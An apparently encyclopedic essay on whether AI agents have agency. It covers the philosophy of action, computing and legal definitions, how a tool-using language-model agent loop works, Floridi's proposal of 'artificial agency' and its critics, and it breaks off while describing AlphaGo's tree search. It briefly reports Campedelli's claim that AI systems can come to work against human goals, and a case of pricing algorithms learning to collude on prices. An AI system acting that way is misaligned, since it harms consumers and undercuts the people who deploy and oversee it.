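# Agentic AI and the question of a new form of agency

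## What an agent has meant in philosophy, computing and law

Agentic AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that work through a task over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools, without a person directing each step. These systems, or AI agents, now complete long pieces of work, deal with other people and firms on their users' behalf, and sometimes outperform humans at the same job. Their developers routinely call them agents, but philosophers disagree about whether the name is more than a label. Some hold that nothing can act without beliefs and desires, while others require much less. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argues that AI systems have a new kind of agency, "artificial agency", which needs neither intelligence nor understanding.

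Part of the trouble comes from the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces its earliest recorded use in English to an alchemical treatise of 1471, where it means a force that can act on matter. In that sense, a flame or a cleaning fluid is an agent. In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. The dispute is over what else a thing needs for its effects on the world to count as its actions. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers each have their own answers, which were not designed to fit together.

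### Acting for a reason

The philosophy of action begins with the contrast between what a person does and what merely happens to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. Something must be left over, because a sleeper's arm may also go up when someone tickles him, even though he has not raised it.

Most later work on action either builds on or attacks the ideas of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which we can ask "Why?" in a special sense that calls for the person's reason for acting, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*. Davidson agreed that action involves reasons and added, in a 1963 paper, that those reasons are also causes.

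Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the paper, gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that was no reason to alert a prowler he knew nothing about. An act is therefore intentional only under a description. This one is intentional when described as flipping the switch and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler.

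Davidson drew a test for agency from this in a 1971 essay. A person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. By that test, alerting the prowler was the man's act, though he never meant to do it. Davidson also gives the example of someone who deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea. Spilling the coffee is his act because he emptied the cup intentionally. If somebody else jiggles his hand and makes the coffee spill, the spilling is not his act.

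In 1963 Davidson explained what makes an act intentional by a pair of mental states, which he called the primary reason. The first is a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property. This can be almost anything that moves a person, including desires, moral views, social conventions, lifelong traits and passing fancies. The second is a belief that the action, under the description in question, has that property. The man who flips the switch, for example, wants light and believes that flipping the switch is a way of getting it.

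The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry uses an example to show why the desire and belief that explain an action might also have to cause it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Suppose he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, yet he went for the haircut. Davidson thought the only way to explain the difference was that one pair caused the trip and the other did not. Philosophers who reject causes here need another explanation, and a few have offered one based on what Larry would have done if Gus had stocked no soda.

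Davidson himself pointed out a well-known problem with the causal claim. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that loosening his hold would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. One type of solution requires the mental state to keep guiding the movement while it happens. A climber who meant to let go would have moved his hands differently if the rope were sticky, whereas the nervous climber's slip would not have adapted in that way.

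Together, these claims make up the standard account of action, on which to act is to behave intentionally because of one's beliefs, desires or intentions. Intentions joined this list later, when Michael Bratman argued that plans settle what to do in a way that desires cannot. Anscombe's followers look instead to the agent's practical knowledge of what she is doing. For software, the serious obstacle is the requirement to have beliefs and desires. Its lack of limbs probably matters less, because although Davidson took the basic actions to be bodily movements, he included standing still, deciding and computing among them.

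Whether a machine could have beliefs and desires depends on what having them involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry distinguishes two views. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. On that view, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines. Most defenders of the standard account are realists, who require the right internal states with the right content, and it is far from clear that any AI system has those. Davidson was stricter and thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which ruled out animals. His condition is odd to apply to a machine that produces fluent text, but meeting it would not establish that the machine thinks, because he made language necessary for thought, which does not make it sufficient.

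Others object that the standard account demands too much. Philosophers who start from biology find agency in bacteria, which regulate their exchange with their surroundings and keep themselves alive without representing anything. The *Agency* entry suggests reconciling these views by treating the standard account as a description of one central kind of agency, intentional agency, while allowing for simpler and more refined kinds.

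Harry Frankfurt made the best-known proposal for something above it in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or to lack, some first-order desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Pomona College lecture notes on his paper explain the distinction with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

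Frankfurt called creatures without second-order volitions wantons, and he counted all non-human animals, small children and some adults among them. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and does not want to act on it; when he does, he can describe himself as moved by a force that is not his own. The other takes the drug and has never considered whether he wants to want it. His desires may conflict, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. A wanton can reason perfectly well about how to get what he wants, so Frankfurt did not think that rationality makes a creature a person. An AI system could therefore be very good at planning and still be a wanton.

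One objection to Frankfurt's scheme, raised in the Pomona notes, is that people could also have desires about their second-order desires, so it is unclear why the second order should be decisive. Alfred Mele defended the standard account against critics who went further than Frankfurt, replying that it was only ever a theory of what it takes to act intentionally, not of human action at its finest. That seems right, and it means that there are two tests to apply to a machine. The first is whether it acts for reasons, and the second, much harder test is whether it cares which reasons move it.

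### Agents in computing

Computer scientists, by contrast, needed a name for systems that keep working in changing surroundings without someone at the controls, and they did not want to settle the nature of mind first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from three decades of this work. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, the parts that produce its effects. Because of the words "can be viewed as", whether something counts as an agent depends partly on who is describing it.

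Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, writing in the same year, asked for more. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, sets out their four properties. An agent has autonomy, in that it operates without direct human intervention. It has reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in good time. It has pro-activeness, which means that it takes the initiative towards a goal and does more than respond. And it has social ability, so that it can communicate, cooperate or compete with other agents or with people. (Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders would later work with a shorter list: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.)

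Stan Franklin and Art Graesser asked when a program counts as an agent. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. The last condition rules out a program that sorts a list of names and stops, because its output does not affect its later input. A robot crossing a room meets the condition because moving changes what it sees. The requirement that an agent have its own agenda is harder to apply, since somebody built the robot and gave it the errand.

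The thermostat is the standard example of how much these definitions differ. It senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, so it easily passes Russell and Norvig's test, and Botti uses it as his simplest illustration of an agent. It does less well against the four properties. It runs unattended and responds to change, but it shows initiative only on a generous reading and doesn't interact with other agents. It fits Franklin and Graesser's clause about later sensing fairly well, because the heat it switches on changes the next reading, but its agenda is that of the householder who set the dial.

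Some computer scientists have drawn the line so as to shut the thermostat out. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define what they call functional agency by three conditions:

1. The system generates actions in the direction of some objective, using information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. It can adapt its behaviour when that relation changes, so as to keep up or improve its performance.

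A thermostat meets the first condition and fails the other two. Its designers took account of the physics of heating, but the device itself has no model of it. If someone wired it backwards, so that "on" cooled the room, it would keep switching "on" in the cold. Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. They rate a self-driving car above a language model on the second condition because the car models how steering changes its position, while the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. That rating applies to a language model without tools, and even then many people would dispute it.

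A thermostat does not meet the standard account of agency. Something inside it causes the switching, such as a metal strip that bends, but the bent strip is not a desire for warmth, and the device has no belief that closing the circuit will produce warmth. There is no description under which it turned on the heating intentionally, whereas a woman who gets up shivering and turns the dial can say why she did it. An instrumentalist may object that we *can* predict the thermostat's behaviour by treating it as wanting the room at twenty degrees. Botti, citing Dennett, calls this a useful abstraction even where a device has no literal beliefs or desires. The thermostat's failure is therefore clearest on the realist reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the issue by characterising AI agents in a way that does not require human-like mental states.

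### How a present AI agent works

A current AI agent has two main parts, a language model and a scaffold. The language model is trained on very large amounts of text and continues whatever text it receives. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool can be a web search, a program that runs code, a connection to an email account or a way to call another agent. Anthropic, an AI developer, introduced a version of its Claude 3.5 model that could receive screenshots, move a cursor and click.

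Say a user asks for a list of last month's unpaid invoices, with a draft reminder for each.

1. The scaffold assembles a text that contains the request, some standing instructions, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model takes in this text and generates a continuation. If work remains, the continuation includes a tool call, a short message in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs: here, list the files in the folder "invoices".
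3. The scaffold runs the tool. For risky steps it may first ask a person to approve.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a list of file names or perhaps an error message, to the record.
5. The loop starts again with the longer record. The next tool call might open the first file; after an error message, it might try another folder.

The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer instead of calling a tool, when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person stops it. The model's parameters usually don't change during the task, so any adaptation comes from the growing record. This is why the record matters so much to what the system does next.

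The candidate for agency is therefore the model and scaffold together. The model has to work out which file to open, and the scaffold has to open it, because the model only produces text. Miehling and colleagues consider a larger system, made up of several agents and the people and environment they interact with, and argue that it can have a collective agency greater than that of its parts.

There is little doubt that an AI agent of this kind meets the computing definitions. It senses and acts, runs without step-by-step control, responds to errors, works towards a goal and exchanges messages with people and other agents. Its actions at one step affect its input at the next. Its programmers wrote the loop but did not specify the steps, so it also fits a 2023 definition from Shavit and colleagues, quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which agentic systems act towards goals over an extended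 period "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

The standard account is harder to apply to a model. Before a tool call, the model often generates a sentence such as "the invoices are probably in this folder, so I should list its contents". This closely resembles what Davidson called a primary reason, an end together with a belief about the means, and because the sentence enters the record, it can influence what the model does next. A thermostat produces nothing similar. Whether the sentence expresses a belief and a desire, or only has the form of doing so, is an old dispute between realists and instrumentalists, and the model is a much harder case than the thermostat.

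### Acting for someone, and answering for it

In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, under certain conditions, and the arrangement creates a chain of authority and responsibility between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the examples of attorneys, who have obligations to their clients, and company directors, who have duties to shareholders. The doctrine of agency governs the extent of an agent's authority, what the agent must disclose, how loyal it must be and when it may delegate to a subagent. Davidson was asking about a different sense of agency, one that applies even to a castaway who acts on no one else's behalf.

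Writers on AI have borrowed legal vocabulary and now commonly call the person whose instructions an AI agent follows its "principal". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the controlling party could in some cases be another AI system. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to go from saying "this software carries out my instructions" to saying "this software is my agent", a phrase with legal consequences.

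Three other terms are closely related to "agent". A *moral agent* can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. A *moral patient* is a being to whom others owe moral consideration, whatever its abilities. A *legal person* is an entity that can hold rights and duties in law, such as a human being or a company. A healthy adult is an agent and all three of these, so everyday speech seldom needs to distinguish them. A newborn child is a moral patient and a legal person, but no one blames it for anything. A dog that takes a sausage from the table acts, on most views, and can suffer, but it has not committed theft. A company can own property and owe money, but no one supposes that it feels pain.

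Philosophers disagree about where moral agency begins. Fritz J. McDonald has urged Kantian philosophers to consider Frankfurt's view, which defines a responsible person by certain effective higher-order desires. The law often requires less. Hornsby (1998) observes in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* that recklessness, negligence and strict liability all allow the law to hold someone responsible for an effect when nothing the person did or failed to do was intentional. She concludes that legal and moral questions need a broader notion of agency than the theory of action supplies by itself. A machine that lacks intentions is therefore not automatically exempt from every kind of liability, and extending a liability rule to a machine would not show that it had intentions.

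Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, would rather distinguish levels of agency than ask whether AI systems are "really" agents. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records a May 2026 symposium at which he described three. Minimal agency is goal-directed, adaptive interaction with an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds reflection on those states and the ability to revise them in light of reasons. Davidson's man at the switch belongs on the second level, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict comes at least close to the third. Sebo ties moral status and responsibility more closely to the upper two levels, so a system could count as a minimal agent without fully raising questions about either.

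### How "agentic" came to describe software

The adjective "agentic" came to computing from psychology. Botti traces its spread in academic writing to the psychologist Albert Bandura's book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986). Bandura used it to describe the human capacity to act intentionally, make decisions and exercise control over one's surroundings. He rejected the view that people only react to outside forces.

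Computer scientists worked on agents for decades while rarely using the word "agentic". Yoav Shoham proposed "agent-oriented programming" in 1991, a standards body for communication between agents began issuing specifications in 1996, and earlier conferences merged into a single annual one in 2002. "Agentic" came into use in AI in the 2020s, when developers started building agents on language models. Businesses quickly adopted the term, and the software company Salesforce announced a goal of one billion deployed agents by the end of 2025. Some industry writers now use "AI agent" for a single program and "agentic AI" for several working together. Botti thinks the older terms "agent" and "multi-agent system" already covered this distinction.

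He complains that the new vocabulary hides old knowledge, and he is largely right about the vocabulary, since Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties describe the invoice-chasing agent fairly well. But an agent can fit an old description and still work differently. In an older school of agent design, programmers built programs around components named "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", and decided what those components were. The sentence about the folder was generated by a language model, and no programmer wrote it.

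Philosophers have begun to write about AI agents. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that they searched PhilPapers, the discipline's main index, on 1 October 2026 and found 140 published papers by professional philosophers on AI agents or agentic AI since 2023. They warn that "agentic" is a technical label in engineering and that agency means something rather different in philosophy.

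The largest difference may be where the goals come from. In Bandura's account, agentic people pursue their own ends. Miehling and colleagues state that functional agency includes autonomy over the means to a given goal but not over the choice of goals. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University drew the same distinction at the May symposium. He suggested that an agent in philosophy directs itself towards its own ends, while an AI agent adapts and interacts to serve ends that someone assigned. Sebo, on the same panel, cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than human beings, whose own aims are shaped a good deal by biology and upbringing.

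## Floridi's proposal of artificial agency and artificial social agency

Floridi holds that an AI system can act without having beliefs, desires or ends of its own. He began developing this view in 2004, when he and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders defined an agent by its observable behavior. In 2023 he argued that AI had separated acting successfully from being intelligent, and in 2025 he introduced the terms "artificial agency" and "artificial social agency" for the kinds of agency these systems have.

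### Agency at a level of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders wanted a definition of an agent that did not depend on whether machines have minds. They chose three criteria, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds into its own account of AI agents:

1. *Interactivity*: the system and its environment act on each other.
2. *Autonomy*: the system can change its own state without direct control from outside.
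3. *Adaptability*: the system learns from its interactions, so that the rules by which it changes state can themselves change.

Autonomy and adaptability are easy to confuse. A traffic light on a timer is autonomous because it changes from red to green by itself, but it isn't adaptable because its timing stays the same however long the queues get. If it counted cars and over some weeks gave the busier road a longer green, it would be adaptable, because its rule would have changed as well as its state. Floridi and Sanders had already departed from the standard account of action, since none of their criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) refers to beliefs, desires or intentions.

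Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what the observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders use the term *level of abstraction* for the set of observable features someone uses to describe and judge a system. The buyer of a used car looks at its price, mileage and paintwork, while a mechanic looks at the brakes and the engine. They may disagree about whether the car is in good condition without either being wrong. Floridi and Sanders think the question "Is this an agent?" likewise has no answer until someone has said which features count.

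Their worked example is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the AI researcher Donald Michie built out of matchboxes. Each box stands for one position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it stand for the available moves. On MENACE's turn, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position, and its colour decides the move. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the beads it played in that game. If it wins or draws, the operator puts them back and adds more of the same colours. Losing moves gradually become less likely, and after enough games MENACE plays well.

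Whether MENACE counts as an agent depends on what the observer can see. An observer who watches only the board during a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent, and nothing on the board dictates which move it will make, so it seems interactive and autonomous. But its way of choosing moves stays the same throughout the game, so it isn't adaptable and does not count as an agent. An observer who watches a long series of games sees the play improve, and at that level MENACE meets all three criteria. If this second observer then looks inside the matchboxes, they find that the improvement comes from a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and there is much less reason to say that the machine changes its own rules.

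Once an observer has chosen a level of abstraction, whether a system meets the criteria for agency at that level is a matter of fact, so a system is not an agent merely because somebody chooses to see it as one. People can also argue about which level suits their purpose. But the criteria do not determine which level is right, and several objections to Floridi rely on this.

Language models present the same problem as MENACE. Someone who sees one short exchange sees no learning, much as in a single game, while someone who follows the model through its training sees a great deal. AI agents complicate this because their growing record allows what Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, describes as behavioural adaptation without any learning in the parameters. At a level of abstraction that includes the record, an AI agent that tries a second folder after an error message adapts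 within the task and meets the 2004 criteria fairly comfortably.

### Successful action without intelligence

The 2004 criteria neither require nor exclude intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) went further and argued that language models do not think, reason or understand. In his account, they work statistically on the formal structure of texts, and in that way do what people do by grasping what texts mean. Their output is often indistinguishable from a person's. He concluded that we have "liberated agency from intelligence", an idea he called *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding.

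Some of Floridi's evidence came from mistakes made by AI systems. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to work out that the answer was Laura. He remarked that such errors tend not to last, and examples like this have become weak evidence about what AI systems can do. His main argument does not depend on them, though, because it concerns what produces the systems' successes.

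Floridi distinguishes this agency from a mere physical effect by contrasting it with a sea wave. A wave that flattens a sandcastle makes a difference to the beach, but it can make only that difference and cannot learn to make another or a better one. He argued that ChatGPT could improve because its developers had used reinforcement learning, in which outputs earn rewards and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. (MENACE's beads are a very simple version of the same idea.) He thinks people had previously met this sort of agency only in animals, or in the gods and spirits they believed in, and never in something they had made.

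Floridi gave a fuller defence in a conversation published in Public Seminar (2025). His example is a visitor to his kitchen who finds clean dishes and cannot tell whether Floridi or the dishwasher washed them. The result is the same, but the processes are very different, and nobody concludes that Floridi and the dishwasher are the same kind of thing. He thinks that content, too, can now be produced in two ways, and that we cannot infer the process from the product.

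Floridi's other analogy is a jigsaw of a million pieces, which a person and a machine assemble on opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person, at the front, sees *The School of Athens* take shape and finds it hard to believe that whoever is placing the pieces does not know what they depict. The machine works from the back, where all the pieces are white, and completes the picture because it has learned which shapes fit together. Floridi takes the analogy to support the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers manipulate symbols by their form and have no access to their meaning. He considers the opposite view a new kind of animism, like supposing that trees whisper because they have wishes.

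Floridi uses the idea of *enveloping* to explain, in part, how something without understanding could succeed so often. A dishwasher works because it washes dishes inside a closed box with racks, jets and a drain, and it would be useless at a sink. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, to a set of essays on Floridi's book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, presents enveloping as the condition for separating agency from intelligence, since people rebuild the environment around the machine until the task no longer calls for intelligence. Floridi describes this as translating difficult tasks into complex ones, which require less skill but may require far more computation.

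Floridi makes the same point by comparing chess and football. The rules of chess create its moves, so castling does not exist without them, whereas people could kick a ball around before anyone wrote the rules of football. He argues that AI does best where the rules create the whole activity, as in chess.

The concept of enveloping fits present AI agents rather well. The invoice-chasing agent works with files, email addresses and payment systems that people had digitised long before for their own reasons, so much of the office was already an envelope. A critic could object that if the envelope explains much of the agent's success, the system inside it deserves less of the credit. Floridi could reply that people depend on prepared surroundings too. We say that a courier delivered a parcel even though she relied on roads, street signs and house numbers.

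In the announcement for a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi goes even further, describing AI as acting effectively without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He suggests that we ask what kind of agency AI has instead of debating whether it "really" thinks.

### The two categories

Floridi's answer in 2025 was what he called the multiple realisability of agency. Philosophers of mind have long used "multiple realisability" to mean that different physical systems could have the same mental state. A human and an octopus might both be in pain, for example, although their nervous systems are very different. Floridi applies the idea to agency. If something is an agent because of how it interacts with and changes its surroundings, then very different things can be agents, each in its own way. A system could then act without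 a human-like mind, so its actions would not show that it has one, as the dishwasher example illustrates.

In Campedelli's summary, Floridi uses "artificial agency" and "artificial social agency" for a type of agency that differs from three more familiar ones: *biological purposefulness*, which we might see in a plant that turns towards the light; *mechanical determinism*, such as that of clockwork; and *human intentionality*, which the standard account describes. An AI agent has no metabolism to maintain, its programmers did not fix each of its steps in advance, and, if Floridi is right, it has no intentions.

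Campedelli says that his own notion of computational agency overlaps almost perfectly with artificial agency, so his account also indicates what artificial agency includes. He lists the ability to solve very complex and specialised tasks in a very short time and to operate on a massive, distributed scale. He adds that such systems can even come to work against human goals, but this is contentious, and he cites an opposing view that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. Artificial social agency is the corresponding category for artificial agents in their social form.

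Speed and scale seem to be differences of degree. A firm with ten thousand clerks also works fast and in many places at once, and describing its clerks' agency did not require a new term. The case for a new category therefore rests mostly on AI agents' ability to learn while lacking understanding and intention. If critics could show that AI agents have intentions, or that learning without intentions is not enough for agency, little would remain to distinguish the proposed category.

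Campedelli, who writes for criminologists, accepts Floridi's distinction but thinks that the computational side alone leaves too much out. He divides the agency of AI systems into three dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Making decisions, carrying out complex plans and learning from the environment | Continuous human instruction |
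| Social | Influencing the environment and altering relationships with people and other machines | Consciousness, intent or other mental states |
| Legal | Potential status as a subject of rights, duties and responsibilities | Legal personhood at present, which AI systems lack |

His social dimension draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that analyses people and things on equal terms as participants in society. One of his examples, taken from surveys of the risks of multi-agent systems, shows why this dimension would be useful to a criminologist. Pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market and in online retail learned to keep prices at a collusive level, although no person had explicitly intended it. The collusion arose from the way the algorithms responded to one another and did not require any of them to understand what a cartel is.

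The social dimension, however, is rather broad. If it requires only tangible effects and altered relationships, a new footbridge between two villages qualifies. Campedelli narrows it by making "interactive autonomy" its central feature, which excludes the footbridge but makes the social dimension depend on the computational one. The legal dimension is different in kind, because a legislature or court grants or withholds rights and duties, while planning and influencing others are things a system can do. Two identical programs could therefore have different legal status in different jurisdictions. It seems better to treat Campedelli's scheme as three questions to ask about an AI agent than as three parts of a single property.

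### Objections to calling it agency

Octopuses provide one of the neatest objections to the 2004 criteria. Much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and an arm can explore and grasp with little direction from the central brain. *From AI to Octopi and Back* presents the arm as something that meets all three criteria. It acts on its surroundings and responds to them, it does so without constant control, and it adapts. Yet the arm is not an agent, the paper contends, because we cannot make sense of its behaviour by considering the arm alone. When an arm closes around a crab, the octopus is the one catching its dinner. AI systems likewise only look like agents, and the paper proposes that we see them as a kind of "scaffold", in the sense of a support for what others do. (This is a different use of the word from the software around a model.)

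Floridi's best reply appeals to levels of abstraction. A biologist who studies one octopus arm, ignoring the rest of the animal, may find it useful to treat the arm as an agent, while someone who watches the whole octopus will treat the arm as a limb. On his view neither is wrong, just as neither observer of MENACE was. But accepting this reply means rejecting what most people believe, which is that the arm only *seemed* to be an agent before we saw what it was attached to.

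A second reply avoids this problem. A thing can be part of something larger and still act, as a clerk does in a company. The problem with counting the arm as an agent is that it has no tasks apart from the octopus's. AI agents fall between the clerk and the arm. They get their tasks from users, as the arm serves the animal, but a firm can copy an AI agent, move it to another user and give it unrelated work, which is not possible with an arm. The octopus example shows that the three criteria are too weak to capture what we ordinarily mean by an agent, but it is less convincing as an analogy for AI systems.

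In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier rejects Floridi's claim that language models lack intelligence, but doubts that they are agents. She wants AI researchers to use "agent" more narrowly, in a sense closer to its meaning in the philosophy of mind and action. She proposes that an agent is an entity that things can be "up to". For instance, it is up to me whether I wave to a neighbour, but not whether my heart beats, although both movements originate in my body.

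The condition fits the difference between the wave and the swimmer better than adaptability does, because a swimmer who never learns anything new can still decide whether to turn back. How much the condition excludes depends on how we read it. On a weak reading, something is up to a system if the system settles it and no one else already has. The order in which an AI agent opens the invoice files is up to the agent in that sense, because neither the user nor the programmer chose it. On a strong reading, the system must have been able to do otherwise with everything else exactly as it was. An AI agent may well fail that test, but philosophers who believe in determinism think that human beings fail it too.

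Floridi could accept the weak reading with little change to his proposal. He can answer the strong reading by saying that van Lier describes human agency and then requires every agent to have it, whereas he claims that a different form exists. But this reply doesn't answer her point about vocabulary. If "agent" already has a demanding meaning in philosophy, readers told that AI is a new form of agency will naturally assume that it has some of what the word implies, such as control over what it does.

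Wong (2025) objects that many writers give ethical or practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but assume, without asking, that artificial agency is possible. He includes Floridi's 2023 paper among his examples. The criticism is fair to that paper, a short editorial in which Floridi announces a new form of agency but does little to show that it *is* agency. It is less fair to his earlier work with Sanders, in which they stated their criteria for agency and tried them out on cases. The appeal to multiple realisability can also be read as an attempt to show that artificial agency is possible.

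Even so, a definition does not answer Wong. Defining a fish as any animal that lives in water would make whales fish, but it would teach us nothing about whales. Floridi needs a reason to think that his three criteria pick out agency and not some wider class of self-adjusting systems. The multiple realisability thesis cannot supply that reason, because it holds only that agency, once we know what it is, may take many forms. The abstract for PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* raises a related worry. It notes that Floridi and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both define AI in terms of agency, and argues that a definition of AI should leave open whether AI technologies are agents. That seems sensible, because if AI is artificial agency by definition, nobody could discover that some AI systems lack agency.

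At most, Floridi can reply that his concept is useful. It groups systems that learn, act without constant control and cause effects their makers did not plan, and those are the systems engineers and lawmakers have to worry about. I think that is a good reason to have the category, though it need not be called "agency".

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, are suspicious of the name for a different reason. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions, so no one can locate or measure it in an individual, and that its status can vary with the observer and with the social, technical or legal context. Floridi similarly makes agency depend on how someone describes a system, but Timaite and Castelle also ask who gains from the description. A company might want the public to see its models as agentic, since this could shift blame from the company to the model. Levels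 of abstraction offer some protection, because people using them must say which features they are counting and for what purpose, but a company can still choose the features that suit it. Floridi would probably share the concern, since he criticised large AI companies in the *Public Seminar* conversation for answering only to the markets.

### Objections to denying intelligence

Other critics accept that AI systems are agents but dispute the claim that they lack intelligence. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano replies to Floridi that AI systems solve problems, and that whether this counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition. He mentions the Italian botanist Stefano Mancuso, whose popular books attribute intelligence to plants. If the definition is broad enough to include plants, it would be odd to exclude a system that can summarise Dante.

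Floridi told his interviewers that there are more than twenty notions of intelligence, and that he denies AI something more specific, which he calls semantics in the strong sense. Bees signal to one another where food is, but people use language to make sense of the world, to see a jungle *as* a jungle and to think about other places and times. On this reading, the title of his 2023 paper overstates the case, and "agency without understanding" would be more accurate. Striano could accept that phrase without giving up his claim about problem-solving.

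It is harder to show that the understanding is missing. An essay from the Long Now Foundation objects to critics who insist that a model cannot be intelligent no matter what it does. Floridi comes close to that position when he says that the product reveals nothing about the nature of its source. If so, no output, however good, could count in a model's favour. He might say that mistakes are different because a peculiar error can reveal the process, as when a dishwasher flips a light plastic cup and fills it with dirty water. That would explain why he used the question about Laura, but then his evidence becomes weaker each time developers remove an error.

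The jigsaw analogy does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that a language model works only with form. Floridi stipulates that the pieces are white on the machine's side, and their outlines reveal nothing about the picture. But the "shape" of a word, for a language model, comes from the words that appear around it across an enormous number of texts, and those patterns reflect much of what we know about jungles. Searle and Floridi would say that this is still only form. Their opponents would say that a system that tracks all those relations, and uses them correctly in new cases, understands at least part of what the words mean.

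Floridi also attributes agency, but not intelligence, to very different kinds of systems. His distinction between process and result may justify this imbalance. If "agency" refers to what a system does and "understanding" to how it does it, a dishwasher could share agency with a person but not understanding. But on the standard account, whether a movement counts as an action depends on how it comes about, which is why the nervous climber's slip did not count as letting go intentionally. A defender of that account could use the dishwasher example to argue that, when the process is so different, the result alone should not persuade us that anyone has acted.

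An AI system that understood a little could still be an agent under the 2004 criteria, which do not exclude systems that understand. It would be a problem only for Floridi's later category of artificial agency, which he characterises by a lack of intelligence. A system could then lose its artificial agency by becoming more intelligent, even if its behaviour did not change.

### Success by whose standard

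The 2004 criteria leave out goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls this omission strange, because people usually design artificial systems to meet specific objectives. It draws on a rival notion, minimal agency, which explicitly includes goal-directed behaviour, to add a fourth condition, normativity. In the literature on minimal agency, normativity means that the system's behaviour can go well or badly by some standard.

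By 2023 Floridi himself needed a standard of success. Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability only require that a system can change what it does. But a system that acts successfully, or learns to make a better difference, must have something to succeed at. This is what distinguishes it from the wave, which cannot succeed or fail at flattening a sandcastle.

MENACE shows that the standard may come from outside the machine, because its operator decides what counts as better play. Its play improves because the operator adds beads to the matchboxes after a win and removes them after a loss. An operator who did the opposite would get a machine that learned to lose, and that machine would meet the three criteria equally well.

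## AlphaGo and the tests for whether a system has goals

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Most people who watched would have said that AlphaGo was trying to win. Beating a champion might show that a system has a goal, or only that its makers had one and built a system that serves it very well. MENACE also learned to win, but the aim was its operator's.

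### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer can check every way a game might continue, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the possibilities. The *policy network*, which DeepMind had trained on games between strong human players, estimated how likely such a player would be to make each possible move. The *value network* had learned from games that the program played against itself, and it estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

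AlphaGo combined the two in a tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed one line of play into the future. It favoured moves that the policy network rated highly or that had turned out well in earlier lines, with a bonus for moves it had rarely tried.
2. At the end of the line, it estimated who was winning, using the value network and a quick simulation of the rest of the game.
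3. It used this estimate to update its rating of every move along the line.
4. After repeating this many thousands of times, it played the move it had tried most often.

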